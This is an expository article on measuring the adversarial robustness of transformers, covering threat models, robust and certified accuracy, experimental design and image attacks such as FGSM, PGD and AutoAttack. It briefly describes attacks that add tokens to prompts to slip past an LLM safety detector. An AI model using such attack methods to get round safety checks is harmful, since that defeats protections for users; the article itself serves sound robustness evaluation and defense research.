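# Evaluating the adversarial robustness of transformers across data domains, prediction tasks and attacks

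## What an attack on a transformer is and what gets measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. The alteration can be very small, such as a change to the pixels too faint to see, a synonym in place of a word, or a few extra links in a network. Many kinds of models can fail this way, including the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models and many image classifiers. Since transformers now handle text, images and graphs, some researchers claim that one defense can help in all of these. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024), for instance, reports gains from a single modified layer in text classifiers, a chatbot, image models and graph models. Judging such a broad claim requires measuring robustness under many dissimilar attacks and knowing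 what each resulting percentage means.

### Tokens and attention

A transformer works on a list of vectors, one for each token. In a sentence, the tokens are words or pieces of words. The model cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and a linear layer (the patch embedding) turns each patch into a vector. In a graph, such as papers linked by citations, each node is usually represented by one vector.

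The layers then mix these vectors by attention. In the version that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced, every token $i$ yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors. The layer takes the dot product of $q_i$ with each key, divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for token $i$ is the sum of the values under those weights:

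$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

According to *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the attention weights determine how much each token contributes, and the values provide the content. Many language models also apply a mask that sets the weights on later tokens to zero.

A weighted sum of this kind is an average, so one extreme value can change it a lot. Suppose four tokens each have weight 1/4 and value 1, so the output is 1. If an attacker raises one value to 9, the output becomes 3, even though the other three tokens are unchanged. Hou and colleagues derive the same weakness from the fact that $z$ minimizes $\sum_j a_j\lVert v_j-z\rVert^2$. Because the distances are squared, a distant value has a large effect on $z$. Their defense replaces the square with a penalty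 that grows more slowly or levels off. The argument doesn't depend on whether $v_j$ came from a word, a patch or a node, so one might expect the defense to work for all three.

That is a reason to run the experiments, but it can't replace them. The derivation treats the attention weights as given, but an attacker who changes a token generally also changes its query and key, and therefore the weights. The domains also differ in components such as tokenizers, patch embeddings and graph links, and an attack may do its damage there. An attacker who knows about the new penalty can also look for changes that it doesn't suppress.

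### What the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small number $\epsilon$, a changed input $x'$ is adversarial if $\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. That is easy to accept for a photograph in which no color value changes by more than 8/255 of its range, but harder to accept for a sentence in which several words are replaced with near-synonyms.

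The threat model is the full statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one, such as malware being classified as harmless. What the attacker can do is defined mostly by the perturbation limit $\epsilon$, which may be the largest change to any one pixel value, the share of words replaced, or the number of links added or removed. Carlini and colleagues insist on stating all this in advance because otherwise no experiment could contradict the claim that a defense works. The limit also greatly affects measured accuracy. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, an ordinary vision transformer correctly classified 98.74% of unmodified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under one gradient-based attack, its accuracy was 34.61% at a limit of 1/255 per pixel, 1.83% at 4/255 and 0.26% at 8/255.

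Attack effort is a separate quantity: how many steps, restarts, queries or attempts the attacker spends. A smaller perturbation limit makes the model's task easier. Less effort leaves the task as it was and just makes the measurement worse. (A cap on queries can belong to the threat model, if the real service would cut an attacker off.)

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which are either confidence scores or bare labels. Even so, recent black-box attacks on classifiers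 typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack needs even less access. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then tries it on the target, which often works. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, such as the architecture without the parameters.

Evaluations of defenses should start from the white-box case, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Carlini and colleagues support this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse. This implication assumes the best possible white-box attack, and the attack an evaluator actually runs may be weak. For example, a defense can make gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples (gradient masking), which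 is one reason evaluators also need adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defense.

The best-known defense, adversarial training, puts the attack inside the training loop. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) lays out the two alternating steps: change the training inputs so as to raise the model's loss, then update the parameters on the changed inputs. In symbols, training looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

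$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\mathcal{D}(x_i,x_i')\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y_i$ the correct label. The inner maximum is what the attack approximates. The method remains in regular use on transformers; *S2O* (2026) applies it for 40 epochs to two vision transformers that had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. According to Vassilev and colleagues it is expensive, since every round of training includes an attack, and it usually costs some accuracy on unmodified inputs.

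### Robust accuracy, from above and from below

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy asks for more. An input counts only if the model is right on it after every change the threat model allows:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')=y_i\ \text{ for all } x_i' \text{ with } \mathcal{D}(x_i,x_i')\le\epsilon\big].$$

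A claim about robustness "for all" allowed changes is hard to check because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and a limit of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each, which gives about $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Text has fewer candidates, but if an attacker may replace four words in a 40-word sentence, with 50 substitutes for each, there are about 571 billion variants with exactly four replacements, and checking them at a thousand sentences a second would take 18 years.

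Evaluators instead run an attack, which searches for a change that works by trying one or more changed versions of each input. If the attack finds one, the input is not robust. If it finds none, evaluators count the input as robust, even though a working change may still exist. **Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.** *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls it invalid to conclude from a failed attack that a model is robust, because that confuses a failed search with a statement about all cases. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the same point and proposes testing the attack by planting an adversarial example in a slightly altered copy of the defense and checking whether the attack finds it.

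The bound can be very loose. On one adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) lowered the upper bound by more than 22 percentage points compared with an established attack. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the same problem with defenses that randomly alter a prompt before it reaches a safety detector. Measured robustness stayed above 60% even when their attack could add 20 tokens. They don't believe the figure, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means.

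This matters most for comparisons, including any claim that a defense helps. The reported gain is the difference between two upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true gain could be larger or smaller. Suppose the true robust accuracy is 5% with and without the defense. An attack that works well on the undefended model but poorly on the defended one might give measured accuracies of 6% and 40%. The paper would then report a gain of 34 points, although the defense did not improve robust accuracy.

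A certificate approaches the same quantity from the other side. It is a proof, for a given input, that no change within the limit alters the model's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model is right and such a proof exists, so

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

For text, the proof might cover every replacement of up to $d$ words, which is how *CluCERT* (2025) defines its certified radius. A correct proof holds against any future attack within the threat model, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, it covers only the inputs tested, so the model may not be robust on other inputs.

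Such proofs are rare for large transformers, and attention is a large part of the reason. One method uses a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that the output never moves more than $K$ times as far as the input. If the correct answer leads by a large enough margin relative to $K$, no small change to the input can change the prediction. But *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) did certify image models with one to two billion parameters, by removing attention altogether. Its largest model reached 57.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 41.2% certified accuracy for changes with a Euclidean size of up to 36/255, equivalent to moving one color value of one pixel by 36 steps out of 255.

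A second approach, formal verification, computes a set that contains every output the allowed changes could produce. If every output in the set gives the right answer, the model is proven robust to those changes. If some don't, there may be a real adversarial example, or the set may include wrong outputs that the changes can't actually produce. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe such false alarms as frequent and consider transformer verification to be at a very early stage. Their models had at most six layers, and they perturbed one word at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is still far smaller than current language models.

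Randomized smoothing scales better, and its proof doesn't depend on the model's internals. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and aggregates the model's answers. The guarantee applies to this smoothed system, not the original model, and in text it covers only small changes. Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector built on GPT-4o against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens. Most of the evidence on large transformers therefore gives only upper bounds on robustness.

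### One hundred inputs

Take 100 test inputs. The model gets 94 right before the attack. The attacker leaves the six errors alone, works on the other 94 and succeeds on 75, so 19 remain correct. Clean accuracy is 94% and robust accuracy under this attack is 19%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, 75/94, or about 80%. The three figures obey

$$\text{attack success rate}=1-\frac{\text{robust accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

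Hou and colleagues report similar numbers for BERT, a widely used language model. Its accuracy on a news-topic dataset fell from 94.2% to 19.7% under a word-substitution attack, and they list the attack's success rate as 78.9%. The formula gives 79.1%. This small gap is not a concern, because clean accuracy may have been measured on a slightly different set of articles. The gap is larger for one rival defense in the same table, which has a clean accuracy of 94.3%, an accuracy under attack of 38.2% and a reported success rate of 50.5%. The formula gives 59.5%, so the reported success rate is probably an error.

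Clean accuracy sits in the denominator, and this makes the success rate easy to misread. Here is the undefended model again with four invented rivals, on 100 inputs that fall evenly into four classes:

| Model | Right before attack | Right after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94 | 19 | 75/94 = 79.8% |
| Defense A | 60 | 19 | 41/60 = 68.3% |
| Defense B | 50 | 17 | 33/50 = 66.0% |
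| Defense C | 93 | 39 | 54/93 = 58.1% |
| Same answer every time | 25 | 25 | 0/25 = 0% |

Defense A lowers the attack's success rate by more than 11 points, but no more inputs survive the attack than without it. The rate falls only because the model now gets 34 easily attacked inputs wrong before the attack starts, which leaves fewer for the attacker to break. Defense B lowers the success rate further but is worse on both other measures. Only Defense C increases the number of inputs that survive.

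The last row shows that robust accuracy can mislead too. An attack can't change the predictions of a model that ignores its input, and here such a model beats the undefended one by six points after the attack. It would even receive a perfect certificate on its 25 correct answers. Training can produce such a model by accident. When Yan and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training on photographs of house numbers, their model ended up predicting from the class frequencies. Reporting clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy makes such a model easy to spot.

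Some papers report one minus the attack success rate as robustness. For Defense A, this would be 31.7%, while its robust accuracy is 19%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports such a figure alongside certified accuracy and warns that their denominators differ, because the first excludes inputs the model got wrong before the attack and the second includes all inputs. Multiplying the first figure by clean accuracy gives it the same denominator as the second.

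## Choosing what to test, and why breadth can strengthen a claim

An evaluator measures a gain in robust accuracy on a particular model, dataset and attack. The claim that the gain is meant to support is usually wider. "Improves robustness across tasks" is compatible with almost any table of results, because it leaves open which tasks, how large an improvement and what would count as a failure. So the first step, before any experiment, is to write down a version that could turn out to be false. For example:

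> With the same parameters in every test, the defense raises accuracy under attack by at least 3 points and lowers clean accuracy by at most 2 points. This holds for sentiment and topic classification, under word and character substitution, with 5%, 10% or 20% of words altered, on five named checkpoints.

This sentence defines a grid of 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 cells. Each cell is one combination of data, task, attack, perturbation limit and backbone (the architecture and checkpoint to which the defense is added). In each cell, the evaluator compares the defended model with the undefended one. The claim holds only if the defense meets both thresholds in all 60 cells with the same setting.

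### How much a gain in another cell is worth

A result supports a claim to the extent that it would have been unlikely had the claim been false. Suppose a defense did well on one checkpoint, and there are two explanations: the defense works, or it happens to exploit a quirk of that checkpoint. If it works, a gain on each new backbone has a probability of, say, 0.95. If it was a quirk, a new backbone is a coin toss. Four independent backbones that all show a gain then favor the real effect by

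$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^4\approx 13\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand should now be about 93% confident that the effect is real. The result is such strong evidence only because the test could have counted against the effect. With three gains and one failure, the ratio would be $1.9^3\times(0.05/0.5)\approx 0.7$, which slightly favors the quirk.

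Another rival explanation is that the attack is too weak to break the defended model anywhere, although a better attack would. Under this explanation, the probability of a gain on each new backbone is also 0.95, so the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and stays at 1 however many backbones are tested. Breadth counts only against explanations that predict something different in the new cells.

*Robustness Tokens* (2025) may be a real example of this. The defense adds a few trained tokens to a vision transformer's input. Its developers trained the tokens against projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the image in the direction that raises the loss, and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Accuracy rose on all six checkpoints of the image model DINOv2, from 0.3% to 24.2% on the least improved and from 1.8% to 60.1% on the most improved. If the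 six results were independent coin tosses, they would favor a real effect by 47 to 1. But the checkpoints are three sizes of one model, each in two variants, so they could easily share a quirk. The paper also describes the attacks as crafted "on the original DiNOv2 models". If that means the undefended models, all six results come from transfer attacks, and testing a seventh checkpoint the same way would not help.

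### Attacks that the defense has not met

Testing with several attacks makes it less likely that a defense tuned to one attack will look robust in general. This tuning can happen without any intent to mislead. Adversarial training deliberately fits a model to the attack used in training, and developers also tune a defense when they adjust a parameter until its score against an attack improves.

An evaluator can vary how an attack searches or what kind of change it may make, and defenses can respond differently to each kind of variation. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compared adversarial training with purification, which tries to clean an input before the model classifies it. Adversarial training was more robust when the search method changed within one threat model, while purification was more robust when the attacker switched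 to a different norm, the measure of a change's size. The usual norms are $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one value; $L_2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change; $L_1$, the sum of the absolute changes; and $L_0$, the number of values changed.

The most systematic study of search methods is by Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They took well-known attacks apart into six interchangeable components:

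- the loss function that the attack follows (4 options)
- the saliency map, a rule for deciding which input features to push (3, including none)
- the norm that shapes each step (3)
- the optimizer (4)
- a random starting point (on or off)
- a change of variables that keeps values in their valid range (on or off)

Every combination is an attack, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, 568 of them new. Sheatsley and colleagues ran them on seven datasets, against both normally and adversarially trained classifiers. For each budget, they recorded the lowest accuracy to which any attack reduced the classifier, then ranked each attack by how close it came to that minimum across budgets.

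No attack was best at every budget. Attack rankings agreed fairly well among threat models that used the same norm, even when those models weighted computing time differently. They did not agree well across norms, least of all between $L_0$ and $L_\infty$. Adversarial training could also change the rankings. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with an $L_2$ budget and computing time ignored, the ten best attacks on the normal model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the robust one. If researchers pick the strongest attack on the undefended model and reuse it on the defended one, much of the reported gain in robustness could come from the attack being poorly suited to the defended model.

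For new kinds of change, the main benchmark comes from Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 image classifiers, each against one of eight attacks, and then tested them against all eight. Besides attacks limited by the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ norms, the set included one that warps the image, one that alters its JPEG encoding, and others that add fog, snow or a striped noise pattern, always optimized to cause errors. Raw accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare, so they defined a score, Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness:

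$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator adds up the accuracy of model $M$ under attack $A$ at six distortion sizes. The denominator adds up the best accuracy that adversarial training against $A$ achieved at each of those sizes. A score of 100 means that the model does as well against $A$ as models trained against that attack. The mUAR is the mean score over six attacks, leaving out $L_\infty$ and $L_2$.

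Training against stronger $L_\infty$ attacks improved robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks but reduced robustness to the others. Raising the training limit from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the $L_\infty$ score from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. An evaluation with $L_\infty$ attacks alone would have shown only the improvement. Training against $L_2$ attacks reached an mUAR of 50.7, and training against both norms reached 50.9 but took twice the computation.

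In the current version of the paper, from 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced UAR with a simpler score, UA2, the average accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium distortion. Defenders may not train on these eight. The paper now has 19 attacks outside the usual norms, and the other eleven are for tuning defenses and for fuller evaluations. On ImageNet, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 1.6% with normal training, 10.0% with $L_\infty$ training and 13.9% with $L_2$ training.

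The figures for each attack are more informative than the averages. $L_\infty$ training improved ResNet-50 under all eight attacks, but the gain ranged from 0.3 to 17.6 points, so a claim of consistent improvement should also state the minimum gain. The advantage of $L_2$ training over $L_\infty$ training comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where accuracy was 39.7% against 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, $L_\infty$ training is slightly ahead, 10.4% to 10.2%. This table's support for Kaufmann and colleagues' recommendation to use $L_2$ training as the baseline is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages, although the 2019 experiments also favored $L_2$ training.

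Transformers show the same unevenness. A vision transformer trained against $L_\infty$ attacks kept 57.1% accuracy under an $L_\infty$ attack but averaged only 25.8% under the core eight attacks, ranging from 52.6% for JPEG to 8.1% for an attack that overlays colored polygons. DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, averaged slightly higher, at 27.7%.

An evaluator also has to decide which attacks the defense's developers may know about. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) separates work on robustness to several attacks known in advance from work on unforeseen ones. A defense trained on every attack in the grid can support a claim about those attacks, but not about new ones. To test a defense against transfer attacks, *MAPE* (2026) holds out both whole attack methods and three models from training, including a small vision transformer.

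### Perturbation limits

Testing at several perturbation limits shows whether a gain in robustness exists only at a conveniently chosen limit. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, adversarially trained convolutional networks at one limit each and tested them at five. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 was more accurate than one trained at 8/255 against attacks limited to 1/255 (86.8% versus 80.3%), but less accurate against attacks limited to 8/255 (20.5% versus 43.1%). Either model could therefore look more robust if a paper reported only one limit.

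Published rankings also depend on the limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 adversarially trained image models and found that nearly all of them changed rank when the limit moved away from the benchmark's usual value. Under $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defenses moved by at least five positions. The paper proposes using minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of any such change within a fixed limit. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful change found for input $x$, with $d(x)=0$ if the model already gets $x$ wrong. The share of inputs with $d(x)>\epsilon$ then estimates robust accuracy at limit $\epsilon$. One set of runs gives this estimate for every limit, though each estimate is still only an upper bound.

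### Backbones, datasets and domains

Testing a second backbone helps show whether a gain was specific to one checkpoint, and that backbone should resemble the models in the claim. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained image backbones, two training losses, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, for 1,440 configurations. One of the losses was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalizes a model for giving different predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image. TRADES beat ordinary adversarial training overall, but the benefit came from convolutional and hybrid models, and the two losses were equivalent on attention-based backbones. Even with so many configurations, the overall result would have misled someone choosing a loss for a transformer.

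Datasets also have quirks, such as few classes, low resolution, or a superficial feature that survives the attack. Hou and Liu's own defense shows why one dataset isn't enough. It is a single network that takes the perturbation limit as an extra input, and they report that it matches or surpasses a set of models each specialized for one limit. Their main table allows 30 comparisons between the single network and the specialist for the same limit. The single network is ahead in 12 of them and less than a point behind in another five. It wins seven of ten comparisons on CIFAR-10 but only one of ten on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, and in the worst case it gets 21.8% where the specialist gets 39.6%. Testing on CIFAR-10 alone would have made the claim look much better than it does.

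Adding a new task on the same kind of data broadens an evaluation more than adding a new dataset, because the model has to produce a different sort of answer. Gains in both sentiment classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another are harder to attribute to a few telltale words than gains in only one of them.

Changing the data domain, say from images to text, tests whether a defense's gain depends on one input format. A defense might work on photographs because pixel values vary continuously, but fail on text, where an attacker has to swap whole tokens. ProTransformer's claim to help in text, images and graphs needs evidence from all three domains, while a claim about image classifiers needs evidence only from images. An evaluator can check whether the defense beats the undefended model in each domain. But changing each pixel by up to 8/255 isn't comparable to changing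 10% of words, so a gain of 20 points on images and 10 on text doesn't mean the defense works twice as well on images.

### Choosing the cells in advance

The size of a test grid is the product of the number of options on each axis. Four tasks, four attacks, five backbones and three limits make 240 cells. Each cell needs an attack on the defended model and another on the undefended one, so there are 480 runs, which take 20 days on one machine at an hour each. Images often require longer attacks, which add to this time. The evaluator can test a trained model against many attacks and limits without retraining it, but each new task or backbone usually requires training another pair of models.

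Few evaluators can run every cell, and choosing cells after seeing the results can make an ineffective defense look effective. If a defense has no effect and each cell is a coin toss, about 120 of the 240 cells will show a gain, enough to fill several tables with only successes. Evaluators therefore have to finalize the list of cells before the first run, and they should report every cell on it, even those where the defense failed or the code crashed.

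One way to shorten the list is to make sure that every setting meets every setting of the other axes at least once. For the grid above, 20 cells are enough:

| Backbone | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task 1, low | Task 2, medium | Task 3, high | Task 4, low |
| 2 | Task 2, medium | Task 3, high | Task 4, low | Task 1, medium |
| 3 | Task 3, high | Task 4, low | Task 1, medium | Task 2, high |
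| 4 | Task 4, medium | Task 1, high | Task 2, low | Task 3, low |
| 5 | Task 1, low | Task 2, medium | Task 3, medium | Task 4, high |

Low, medium and high are the perturbation limits. If the defense always fails on backbone 3 under attack 2, this design will catch it. The design can miss a failure that occurs only when three particular settings are combined, and it doesn't reduce training, since you still have to train every backbone on every task. Drawing 20 cells at random is simpler but relies more on chance. If the defense fails in 24 of the 240 cells, a random draw will miss all of them about 11% of the time.

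It also helps to avoid tests that nearly duplicate each other. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, Sheatsley and colleagues found that attack rankings carried over almost perfectly from handwritten digits to small pictures of clothing, and from one network-intrusion dataset to another. CIFAR-10 rankings did not match those of any other dataset. Digits and intrusion records are therefore probably a better pair than digits and clothing, if the claim covers both kinds of data. Perturbation types overlap too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* scored configurations under five conditions (clean images, three norms and common corruptions such as blur), and the rank correlation between conditions averaged about 0.80, ignoring sign. For small models the average was only 0.61, so a test that is nearly redundant on large backbones may still be worth running on small ones.

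Scionis and colleagues selected attacks from a pool of seven algorithms by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever algorithm and variant brought the largest improvement per query on 17 defended models. On 13 other models, the resulting combinations came almost as close to the pool's best result as they had on the first 17, with a difference of less than 0.4 percentage points. All 30 models had undergone adversarial training, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues compared robust models with normal ones, which may explain why the rankings on MNIST were reshuffled. It therefore seems sensible to choose attacks by how well they work on defenses that resemble the one under test, though a defense that changes the attention layer may not resemble any of these 30.

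### The case for a narrow, deep test

Testing four hundred backbones can't rule out that the attack was too weak, and the same computation might be more useful in a single cell. Suppose an evaluator spends a month designing a new attack for one defended model. The gain might survive that attack with probability 0.8 if the defense works, and 0.1 if the original attack was just too weak. Survival would then favor a real effect over a weak original attack by 8 to 1. These probabilities are invented, and the second depends on how good the evaluator is at breaking defenses, but the comparison doesn't need them to be exact.

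A deep test also suits a narrow claim. A company that runs one image classifier on one kind of photograph needs to know how that system fails, and it has little use for results on four other backbones. But success in a deep test can't show that the gain would appear on another backbone or dataset, so a broad claim needs both deep and broad tests.

For a broad claim, it makes sense to start with one thorough test in each domain, on the cell where the defense looks strongest, and then run the improved attack across the grid. If the gain disappears in the first cell tested, the claim of a consistent gain is false, and the evaluator can skip the rest.

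## Attacking image transformers

Images are the easiest kind of data to attack hard. Pixel values are almost continuous, so an attacker can compute how the model's loss responds to each of them and change them all at once. Researchers have also settled on standard attacks and limits. A white-box evaluation usually goes in this order:

1. Fix the norm and the perturbation limit.
2. Run a one-step gradient attack, mainly to check that the code works.
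3. Run an iterated attack, adding steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
4. Run AutoAttack.
5. Adapt the attack to the particular defense.

An image that any of these attacks breaks counts as not robust.

### Norms and limits

Let $\delta=x'-x$ be the change to an image whose color values run from 0 to 1. The three common threat models require one of

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\epsilon,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

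The usual values come from the benchmark that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up for image classifiers. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they use $L_\infty$ = 8/255 and $L_2$ = 0.5, and for ImageNet $L_\infty$ = 4/255. RobustBench has no $L_1$ leaderboard, but papers often use 12 on CIFAR-10. For an image with 3,072 color values, these limits mean the following:

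| Limit | Change to each value if spread evenly | Most concentrated change |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ = 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, in any value |
| $L_2$ = 0.5 | 2.3/255 | half the full range, in one value |
| $L_1$ = 12 | 1.0/255 | the full range, in 12 values |

Each limit in the table allows some changes that the others forbid. Changing every value by 8/255, the $L_\infty$ limit, gives an $L_2$ length of 1.74, which is more than three times the $L_2$ limit. But the $L_2$ limit lets a single value change 16 times as much as the $L_\infty$ limit does. So robustness at one of these limits doesn't imply robustness at the others.

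Attack code can easily apply the limit to normalized color values instead of the original ones. Most image models normalize their input by subtracting a mean from each color value and dividing by a standard deviation, which is around 0.225 for ImageNet. If the code adds a change of 4/255 after that step, the original image changes by only 0.9/255, and the model will look far more robust than it is.

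### One step, then many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once and moves every color value by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

The code then clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the loss were linear in the image, no other change within the $L_\infty$ limit would raise it more. The predicted increase is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is why faint changes can do so much damage. If the average absolute entry is 0.02, a limit of 8/255 over 3,072 values gives a predicted increase of 1.9, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 90% to 13%. For an $L_2$ limit, the best single step is $\epsilon\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, where $g$ is the gradient. For an $L_1$ limit, the best step puts as much of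 the change as possible into the values with the largest absolute gradient entries.

Real losses curve, so the direction that looks best at the original image may be a poor one farther away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest image that the threat model allows. For $L_\infty$, this means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. Evaluators usually run the attack from several random starting points within the limit, because a single run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

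The effort of a PGD attack depends on both the number of steps and the step size. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ can only just reach the edge of the allowed region from the original image, leaving no steps to search along the edge. With steps of $\epsilon/4$, the attack can reach the edge in four steps and use the other six to search along it. Reporting "10-step PGD" without a step size therefore doesn't specify the attack effort.

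PGD can in principle reach every image that FGSM can, so if FGSM fools the model on more images than PGD does, something is wrong with the step size, the code or the gradients.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the evaluator to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice inflates robustness. AutoAttack removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

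- **APGD with cross-entropy.** Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls, returning to the best point so far. It follows the usual classification loss.
- **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss.** This pushes the image toward one particular wrong class at a time, normally trying the nine most likely.
- **Targeted FAB.** Instead of raising a loss within a fixed limit, this attack looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a given wrong class. It succeeds if that change is within the limit.
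- **Square.** This black-box attack changes square regions of the image at random and keeps a change if it lowers the lead of the correct class. It needs only the model's scores, so it still works when gradients are useless.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail for trivial reasons. Let $z$ be the logits, the raw class scores before the softmax. If the correct class leads by 10 and someone multiplies all the logits by 20, every prediction stays the same, but the lead becomes 200. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then around $10^{-87}$, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. APGD would have no direction to follow, although the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another. In its targeted form, for correct class $y$ and target class $t$,

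$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. With logits of 12, 3, 2 and 0, and the second class as the target, this is −9/11, or −0.82. Multiplying all four logits by 20 leaves it unchanged. The attack tries to make the value positive, at which point the target class has overtaken the correct one. The formula needs at least four classes, so evaluators of binary classifiers have to use another loss.

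In the standard version, an image that withstands every attack goes through about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, while an easily broken image is dropped after the first attack. Robust models therefore take the most computation to evaluate. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating a large robust transformer on 1,000 images took 5.4 hours on one H100 GPU.

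For a comparison of robust classifiers with human vision, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, checked the accuracy of four models on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. All four had undergone adversarial training, and the limit was 4/255:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
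| Swin-L (transformer) | 196.5 | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 197.8 | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 86.6 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 44.5 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
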